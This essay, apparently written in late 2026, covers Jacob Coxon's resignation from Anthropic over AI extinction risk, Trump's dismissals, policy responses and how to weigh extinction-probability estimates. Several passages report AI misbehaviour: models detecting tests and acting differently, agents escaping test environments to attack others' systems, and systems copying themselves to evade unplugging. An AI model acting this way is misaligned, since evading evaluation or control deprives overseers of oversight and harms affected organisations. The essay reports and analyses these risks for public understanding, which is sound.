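Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. In his thread he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was describing what his colleagues thought possible, so they could contradict him. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes more of the thread, including his assurance that this was "not a marketing stunt" and his remark that many executives sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately".

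At least one colleague publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, while Coxon meant the decade ending around 2030. The Daily Beast's *Angry Trump Cuts Off Female Reporter to Go On Crackpot Rant* later described a warning that AI could kill off humanity "within the decade", which could mean either period.

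That week Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he worried that nobody was ready for the consequences of a rapid and continuing rise in machine intelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). On Friday Joe Benton, another member of Anthropic's alignment team, said that he had resigned two weeks earlier. He thought it unacceptable that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

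Reporters covered Coxon's finances as well as his argument. The headline of Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* mentions the equity he gave up. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI, which Mint did not mention. Both reported his statement to the news site Axios, which was much milder than his post. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

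The Free Press Journal reported more than 115 million views of the post, Mint more than 125 million, and the Los Angeles Times more than 150 million. A view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. Still, the resignation gave reporters a specific event to cover, which extinction claims had rarely done. The extinction statement of May 2023 gave only the opinions of eminent people, whereas Coxon had resigned and lost money by doing so.

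### The "little gear" and the departure from Dallas

Trump had given his first recorded answer by 9 September, though the setting is unclear. "It's going to be fine," he told a reporter, according to the Los Angeles Times. "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." He probably did not say it while boarding Air Force One that day for a Republican convention in Dallas. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript of the six and a half minutes he spent with reporters before take-off, contains no questions about AI.

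It is also unclear what the reporter asked. The Poke's headline, *Donald Trump was asked how he’d stop AI destroying humanity*, suggests a question about extinction, but the article describes one about "cyber technology" and what guards were in place. The article also reproduces a 9 September post in which Senator Bernie Sanders told Trump that no "little gear" would protect humanity from an uncontrolled AI, which helps to date Trump's answer.

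Whatever the question was, Trump assumed in his reply that machines might need stopping. He didn't explain what the gear was or who would build it. His reassurance resembled Barack Obama's joke in 2016 about staying close to the power cord. Coxon disputed that kind of reassurance in an interview with CBS News, saying that a system could copy itself to other computers, so "you unplug it here, but it's actually still over there". His objection holds only if a system can get out and find machines powerful enough to run it before anyone notices.

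On 10 September, as Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, Bloomberg). He immediately added that he was concerned about losing to China, which would leave the United States "in a very bad position". He put the American lead at about a year, which he said is "considered a lot".

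This was a limited denial, followed by counter-risk. Someone can say he has no concerns about a danger because he thinks it is impossible, thinks it is remote, or has not considered it. Only the first reason is a claim about AI, and Trump did not say which one he meant.

The second half of the answer makes an argument, but his own figure weakens it. If the American lead is a year, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead, unless Chinese companies caught up faster by copying them. An open-ended slowdown would use up any lead unless China slowed down too. But winning the race would not help if the winner could not control what it had built, and Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet know how to do that. Coxon also objected, telling Axios that companies use excessive fear of China, and of OpenAI, to justify moving faster.

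### From "fine" to "hoax"

Pressure on Trump grew over the weekend after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on Saturday 12 September calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with his concerns. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort at Doonbeg in Ireland, Trump said that unnamed "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), an NPR report. He also said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", so he had not yet rejected all rules.

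On Monday 14 September, President Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. He described a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. That afternoon he wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" were "a HOAX", and compared them to his impeachments and to claims of Russian interference in elections, according to an Axios report excerpted on the Drudge Retort website (Corky, 2026, *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*).

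In mid-September Trump also used the word "hoax" before an audience, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put him on speakerphone on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and later, "I'm telling you, it's all a hoax." IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports these quotations, crediting the *Washington Post* and ITPro. In the same call he acknowledged that "we have to be careful", but said "that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry". On 21 September he was still mocking people who had said "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

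In less than a week, Trump had gone from saying he had no concerns to predicting that it won't happen, and then to calling it a hoax. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Calling a warning a hoax means claiming that the people who issue it know it is false, and Trump offered no evidence of that. Some may exaggerate, but Coxon had given up shares, and Hubinger had publicly criticised the readiness of a company he still worked for, which people running a hoax would be unlikely to do.

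Other Republicans used the argument about China without the accusation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium. He asked for "balance" and said he wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote to Altman and Amodei that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories, but that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to make them slow down, he supported them. He also told them to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", because they would be liable for the damage if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

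Sacks accepted that the companies might know of a real danger, but he left the decision to them. That will not satisfy someone who fears that one company's mistake could kill everyone, because a company that slows down alone does not slow its competitors. His point about liability is a good one, but since no one could sue after extinction, it explains a fear of lawsuits over cyberattacks better than a claim about extinction.

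### Thirty-two minutes outside the West Wing

On 29 September Trump launched a government website that runs on AI, and said at the launch: "We do not surrender to fears about what technologies will do to us" (Huo, 2026, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, NPR). Later that day he gave a lunch at the White House for nearly 20 technology leaders, including Amodei, Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Afterwards he said he wanted "tremendous self-regulation", according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026).

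He then came out to speak to reporters with several of his guests. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) shows that one of the first questions was who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI," and said he had officially changed the name to "Super Intelligence". He did not answer the question. The transcript shows that the reporter had finished asking it before he spoke, although the Daily Beast reported that he cut her off. Another reporter remarked that it was about more than a name, and a third asked what a bad actor could do with the technology. Trump answered that "a good actor can do tremendous" things in medicine.

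The new name was meant to help with what Trump called a branding problem, since "artificial" sounds fake. It also blurred the distinction between existing AI and what campaigners and researchers call "superintelligence", a future system far more capable than people that they want governments to stop companies from building. If the word covers every chatbot, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a ban on the software on people's phones. By November, a journalist writing about superintelligence in the older sense had to tell readers that the president used the word differently.

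Some coverage suggested that the event ended because a reporter raised an awkward subject. In *Trump Handlers Cut Event*, published on the website Futurism, Wilkins (2026) wrote that someone called out "Mr President you've also called AI a 'hoax,' why should…" and that White House staff immediately began moving the press away. A widely shared clip had a caption saying that Trump "ends event".

The clip does not fully support the headline. The question was about Trump's use of the word "hoax", and the reporter did not get as far as asking about extinction. Wilkins writes that the event was already winding down. Roll Call's timings show that it lasted nearly 32 minutes and that reporters' questions took up six of them, so Trump had hardly been avoiding the press. Amodei, whose essay had done much to bring about the event, spoke for 36 seconds. Trump may have left because of the question or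 because he had finished, and the clip is poor evidence either way.

The incident illustrates the drawback of a flat denial. Trump gave one in mid-September, which Karine Jean-Pierre had avoided doing in 2023. Within about two weeks, a reporter quoted it back to him while the heads of companies that had asked for a slowdown stood beside him.

### What the administration did

Trump's government was meanwhile taking some of the dangers of AI more seriously than his language suggested.

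| Date in 2026 | Step | Danger it seems to address | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A framework for some government oversight of the public release of the most advanced models | Cyberattacks and threats to national security | Unknown, because the details are classified |
| 29 September | An accord, signed by Trump and company heads, under which companies review the risks of their own systems | Risks in general | Voluntary |
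| November | A task-force meeting on how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks | Cyberattacks, including some that AI agents carry out on their own | No mandatory reporting announced |

Trump ordered the June framework after Anthropic told the administration about Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into secure computer systems. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the model had "spooked the federal government". During Trump's visit to Beijing in the spring, the administration had also shown interest in negotiating limits on AI with China, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that only China was happy about calls for caution.

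Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a Constitution", according to The Daily Beast, but gave no details of the controls. Unlike the Constitution, which courts can enforce, an accord that companies can leave without penalty works only if they want to keep it, and Huo reported that the guests disagreed about what to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta did not support one.

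The November meeting dealt with incidents like those that had embarrassed the companies over the summer, when AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology and the task force's vice chair, discussed progress on national standards for reporting such incidents. The members also discussed how to let companies disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. They had little time, because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was close to lapsing. Congress had passed a short extension in September, which was due to end in early December.

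The meeting only partly contradicted Trump's "hoax" remarks, although IBTimes UK presented it as a contradiction. According to its headline, he called "AI safety" a hoax, but in Los Angeles he was talking about robots and AI taking over the world. A person can consistently believe that AI will never take over the world and that it will break into a bank. But both fears involve an AI system acting against its makers' wishes and the makers failing to stop it. Officials who plan for that on a small scale have accepted part of the extinction argument, even if they reject its conclusion.

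Trump's advisers were reportedly divided. A senior industry figure told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about AI that improves itself unchecked. But "most of the administration is accelerationist", the source said, meaning it wants AI built faster. The source added that it was "not clear the president understands the technology". This account comes from one unnamed person who works for the industry, not the administration, but it fits the record, in which officials prepared for AI-powered attacks while the president told audiences not to worry.

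### Two bills and a call from Brussels

The same source said the leading companies were putting more effort into working with Congress than into persuading Trump. Congress had two very different bills before it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had announced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July, according to a Romanian report, Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*. The bill would put independent government auditors inside AI laboratories and create a federal "kill switch" for shutting down agents in an emergency.

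Obernolte's backing of the bill is a sign of how far opinion had moved, since in 2024 he had said that doubts about the danger were growing in Congress. His bill offered a serious version of Trump's "little gear". The switch would be useful against an agent that has broken into a company's computers, but less so against a system clever enough to foresee it, which is the case that worries Coxon. The White House had not formally commented on the bill by mid-September.

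Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would ban developing or deploying superintelligent systems, pause work on advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Whether this ban or the FRONTIER Act's auditors and switch makes more sense depends on whether people can control the most capable systems with enough supervision. Sanders was apparently willing to try both, since the Los Angeles Times listed him and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, among the politicians whom the FRONTIER Act had brought together.

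The European Commission called for global rules on AI in the week of Coxon's resignation, ahead of Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had taken the same line in 2023.

The November midterm elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Two months earlier, Meta had opposed a coordinated slowdown. Sanders responded to Wang that "the new Democratic majority" should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said this could not wait until 2027. Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

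Common Dreams also quoted critics of Wang. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist, denied the danger as flatly as Trump had, though from the opposite side of politics. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote. The risk she saw was that "technofascists" would use the technology to rule.

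### Why the answers hardened

In 2023 the White House deferred, but in September 2026 Trump denied the danger and called China the greater danger. Several things had changed in between, and they explain different parts of this shift.

Who was speaking matters, since a president is free to take a position that a press secretary is not. No press secretary seems to have answered the extinction question from the podium in the autumn of 2026. *Trump WH Goes Into Damage Control Mode With Odd Email* (Boniello, 2026) reports that Katie Zacharia gave her first briefing on 13 October, read mostly from a script, and left after 14 minutes and three questions from friendly outlets. The White House then sent reporters five highlights of the briefing, none of them about AI. They included Trump's campaign travel and Zacharia's family.

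It is therefore fairer to compare two presidents. In April 2023 Joe Biden, also speaking for himself, had conceded that AI could be dangerous, though nobody had asked him about extinction. A change of speaker can explain why the answer became definite, but not why it became no.

Administration policy partly explains Trump's response. The counter-risk argument had been its standard answer since Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025, and Johnson gave a version of it on television. Dismissing the warnings as false was more Trump's own position. Vance had sounded less certain in his interview with Ross Douthat, and neither Johnson nor Sacks called the warnings false. Wilkins notes that Trump himself had earlier expressed concern about the dangers of AI.

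The summer's incidents with AI agents probably helped lead reporters to ask Trump about the danger, but they should also have made a denial harder. The best-known attack took place in July, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Coxon's post prompted the question. The incidents may have made Coxon's warning easier to believe, because editors who doubted that an AI system would ever act against its makers' wishes now had examples in the news.

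Insiders made a clearer difference to the coverage. In 2023 the briefing room had laughed at an outside researcher's prediction. In 2026 the warnings came from people who built the systems, and Bloomberg reported the president's reply seriously. The Poke collected jokes and insults about Trump's "little gear", but none of them mocked the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Lance Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict some of this change, since members of both parties were by then taking the claim seriously. Insiders may also have affected the form of Trump's denial. On 14 September he called the company staff behind the warnings leakers and traitors, which would have made no sense as a reply to an essay in *TIME*.

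The midterms are the hardest cause to assess. Trump had an obvious reason to defend the industry before the vote, because data centres were unpopular in many communities. His post of 14 September described opposition to them and fear of AI as parts of a single conspiracy. Huo thought Trump was trying to convince the public that AI was good for them. But denying the danger was a strange way to seek votes. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 23 percent of Americans said he had handled AI well and 57 percent said he had handled it poorly.

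That poll is weak evidence about his answers on extinction, because people may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or Trump himself. Republicans were also less worried about extinction than Democrats in that October's Ipsos poll, so the denial may have done him little harm among the people he most needed to turn out. If he made it because of the election, he could have dropped it afterwards. He does not seem to have withdrawn the word "hoax" by early December, though a month is a short time for a change of mind.

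## Whether the people making the claim should be believed

When Donald Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, he was accusing the people who voiced it of lying. In the autumn of 2026, more careful critics raised two other objections. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor thought the speakers were mostly sincere but had no basis for their numbers. Trump's adviser David Sacks thought the warnings served companies that wanted rules to shut out their rivals. Each objection needs its own answer, because neither sincerity nor self-interest determines whether a claim is correct.

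### What insiders are in a position to know

Employees of AI companies see models before the public does, and they see test results that the companies may never publish. Jacob Coxon said that current models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently as a result, and that this came up daily in his work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. If he is right, the published safety tests that outsiders rely on may be too reassuring.

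Some insiders also gave up money or a job to speak out. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Rai (2026) reported in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Joe Benton gave up a job on the company's safety team and said he would join METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, it was new for senior staff who were still at Anthropic to agree publicly.

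Evan Hubinger, the most prominent of them, wrote in his post that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to", in the fuller quotation given by Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He leads that research, so few people could know better. But his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade also depends on how fast the technology improves, what rival companies and governments do, and whether people could stop a dangerous system, and he has no special knowledge of most of those things. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and that he later called the risk from today's models low.

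Coxon's claims divide in the same way. He reported that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger and Benton confirmed his report. He also predicted that competition would make companies cut corners. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile newsletter, he answered "No, not yet" when *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was already doing so. The newsletter also noted that he had revealed no hidden memo or incident. His prediction rests on an argument about incentives, which anybody can assess without having worked at Anthropic.

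### Where the "10 percent" comes from

Hubinger's figure sounded familiar because people had been quoting a 10 percent chance of extinction for more than three years. That older number comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016.

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 percent. It asked others how likely "future AI advances" in general were to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 5 percent. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors, writing in the *New York Times*, attributed the 10 percent figure to half of the more than 700 researchers surveyed, though only about 160 had answered that question.

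The next survey was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The medians were again 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the one about control. AI Impacts gave some participants a new version that asked only about the next 100 years, because neither of the other questions had a time limit.

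Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, during the argument over Coxon's resignation. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

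The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If five researchers answered 1, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent, their median would be 10 percent and their mean about 18. Opinion has shifted less since 2023 than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from about 16 to 18 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a modest share of them change their minds.

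In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania pointed out that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. He concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. He is right that researchers don't agree on a number, but three-quarters of them gave at least about 1 percent, which would be an intolerable risk in almost any other industry.

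Only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 responded, down from 15 percent in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried researchers are. For example, if only 30 percent of those who didn't respond would have given a chance of at least 10 percent, the share for everyone invited would be about 32 percent instead of 51. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on methods that it tried to prevent this by writing individually to every author it could reach, paying participants, sending many reminders, and obscuring the topic in the invitation so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views on extinction. Its staff also think that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

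The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave even odds by 2042, but when it asked when every occupation could be automated, which is nearly the same event, they gave even odds by 2098. If rewording a question can move a forecast by 56 years, there is little reason to read much into the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

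People who repeat the figure usually simplify it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median view in the surveys was roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continued. He left out disempowerment, which people could survive, and added a condition that AI Impacts had not stated. Critics of these numbers make such mistakes too. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030", which cuts his ten years to about four.

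| Who gave the estimate | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Expert forecasters in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |

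Hubinger's claim is much stronger than the survey result that seems to support it, because the claim covers only the worst outcome and a single decade.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) cite the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament figures as evidence that such numbers are guesses. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI.

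Forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, because nothing resembles the creation of a superintelligent machine closely enough. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably predict almost no risk, but it would describe current AI and not the systems people fear.

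Another way to estimate a risk is to reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency. Nobody has a similarly reliable theory of how companies and governments will handle a new technology.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, which people may trust if the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring cannot detect exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Even with a good scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which of them was better.

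Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that forecasters of extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

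Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say they are not accusing anyone of intending to mislead, but the numbers mislead anyway. The software engineer Jake Gold writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people assume he has calculated it. Geoffrey Hinton defended the same figure in a BBC interview but acknowledged that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

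One weakness of the critique is that its example of the two forecasters concerns the difference between 1 percent and something far smaller, while Hubinger said more than 10 percent. If 29 independent events each had a 10 percent chance of happening, the probability that none of them would happen is below 5 percent. A track record could therefore expose someone who kept giving a 10 percent chance to things that practically never happen, though only for events that people can observe. Narayanan and Kapoor would still doubt that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction.

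Their argument also applies to low estimates. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether anyone can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if nobody can forecast the risk. By the same reasoning, Trump had no better basis for saying that it won't happen.

Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict what people do because of a number nobody can explain to them. People who fear extinction reply that an explanation based on past cases will never be available in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence, "it may be too late". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that threats to humanity's existence were among the "valid things to worry about", but that many bottlenecks would spread AI's effects over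 decades. This is also a forecast, which he supports by comparing AI to electricity and the industrial revolutions. People who expect superintelligence would reject that comparison because they think superintelligence would be too different from these precedents.

Lohn (2026), writing for a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers need not ask for them as probabilities.

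### Who gains from a warning

Sacks was making the argument about self-interest long before Coxon resigned. In May 2025 he said on his podcast that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry but that Anthropic hyped such worries "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to a compilation in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of "regulatory capture", which means getting a regulator to serve the industry it oversees.

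His reasoning makes economic sense and resembles JD Vance's argument in Paris that costly rules favour large companies. Sacks compared a proposed testing body to a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told TVW that capture and centralized control of AI were the biggest danger.

Sacks also asked why the executives did not act on their fears. In his 13 September post telling Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to go ahead and slow down, he called their companies a "duopoly" and told them to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from antitrust law, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). The next day he told CBS News that it made no sense to run such a company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells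 Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*. This is a good question for an executive who says that extinction is probable. It is a weaker challenge to one who thinks extinction is possible and believes that a more reckless company would build the technology anyway, though that belief also suits anyone who wants to keep building.

The theory of regulatory capture explains some warnings much better than others. It can explain why a company would support costly rules, but not why an employee would give up his shares. Hinton left Google before he began to warn the public. Executives also have reasons to keep quiet. Asianet Newsable noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a slowdown could hurt its revenue and let rivals catch up. But investors might like a product powerful enough to be frightening. Since an executive could gain or lose by warning, his statements on the subject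 are weak evidence.

Opponents of regulation also have interests, though this doesn't show that they are wrong. Nvidia sells AI chips, Meta was trying to catch up with the leading AI companies, and Sacks is a technology investor.

Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Amuse on X's evidence for this was that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread, and that staff of advocacy groups shared the thread within minutes. This shows that Coxon spoke to a reporter beforehand, as most people do when they want a resignation noticed, and that campaigners follow news about their cause. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows any funder directing a post.

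### How far a warning should move a listener

A simple rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, shows why a speaker's interests matter and how much. Let D mean that the danger is real, and W that a particular person warns of it. Then

odds of D after the warning = odds of D before × P(W | D) / P(W | not D).

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely the person is to warn if the danger is real than if it is not. Someone who would warn in either case has a ratio of 1, so his warning should not change anyone's mind.

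Suppose a listener starts by giving D a 5 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. The other percentages below are invented.

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger were real | Would warn if it were not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Loses by warning, and insiders are seldom mistaken | 20% | 4% | 5 | 21% |
| Loses by warning, and insiders are often mistaken | 20% | 10% | 2 | 10% |

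A warning barely persuades listeners when the speaker gains from giving it, because he would probably have said the same thing anyway. It persuades them more when the speaker loses by giving it, though such a speaker is much less likely to warn at all.

The last two rows differ only in how often insiders come to believe in a danger that isn't there. In both, half of insiders would believe in a real danger, and 40 percent of believers would speak out despite what they would lose, so 20 percent would warn. If a tenth of insiders would believe in an unreal danger, 4 percent would warn of it. If a quarter would believe in it, 10 percent would warn. Giving up money is evidence that a person is sincere, but not that the person is right. Coxon's lost shares are therefore a good answer to Trump's claim of a "hoax", but they don't address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

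The table also assumes that the listener picked the speaker before knowing what he would say. In practice, people hear of Coxon because he warned, while reporters write nothing about colleagues who stayed in their jobs. Suppose a hundred insiders faced the choice in the second row. About 20 would warn if the danger were real and about four if it were not, so hearing only four warnings should reassure a listener. Hubinger's view is more informative in this respect, because someone looking for an expert on whether Anthropic could control its future systems might have chosen him, as its head of alignment science, before knowing what he would say.

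Likewise, if an official would dismiss the danger whether or not it existed, the dismissal gives listeners no reason to worry less.

### Many voices from one circle

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the warnings are independent. If five people's warnings each have a ratio of 2 and they reached their views separately, the combined ratio is 32, and the listener's belief rises from 5 percent to 63 percent. If four of them adopted the fifth person's view, the combined ratio stays at 2 and the belief rises only to 10 percent.

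Several of the September warnings were connected. Coxon, Hubinger and Benton had all worked at Anthropic, and Hubinger had been Benton's manager. In Outlook India's *'We May Not Survive This'*, Benton cites Hubinger's estimate and vouches for his sincerity, which is useful as a character reference but doesn't add a second estimate.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* traces many of the warnings to a few rich donors and two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the "rationality" community around Eliezer Yudkowsky. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the community's website LessWrong, as writing that the community's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. According to Amuse on X, one of the donors, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic, and a fund associated with him supports groups that spread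 Coxon's thread.

This history makes the warnings weaker evidence, because an executive who learned the argument from Yudkowsky's circle is not a fully independent source. But it also weakens the charge of hypocrisy, because people who had these fears before they ran large companies did not invent them to keep competitors out.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, a newsletter sympathetic to the warnings, complained that opponents were trying to discredit everyone connected with AI safety through personal attacks. He has a point, since knowing who funded a claim doesn't show that it is false. Shared origins still affect how many separate judgements a list of names represents. Colleagues may also agree because they have all seen the same alarming test results. In that case, their agreement is roughly one piece of evidence, though it could be strong.

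The surveys include many researchers outside this group. Most of those who answered the AI Impacts survey have never worked at Anthropic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The respondents' views are not fully independent, though, since many of them have probably read the same books and headlines.

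### False alarms and honest numbers

A warning that proves wrong may make people ignore the next one, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Weather forecasters have the best data, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

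Later research is less worrying. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States for a 2019 paper. They found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter, partly because people had little idea what the rate was. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat roads against ice. Many false alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but stating the probability of frost helped them make better decisions.

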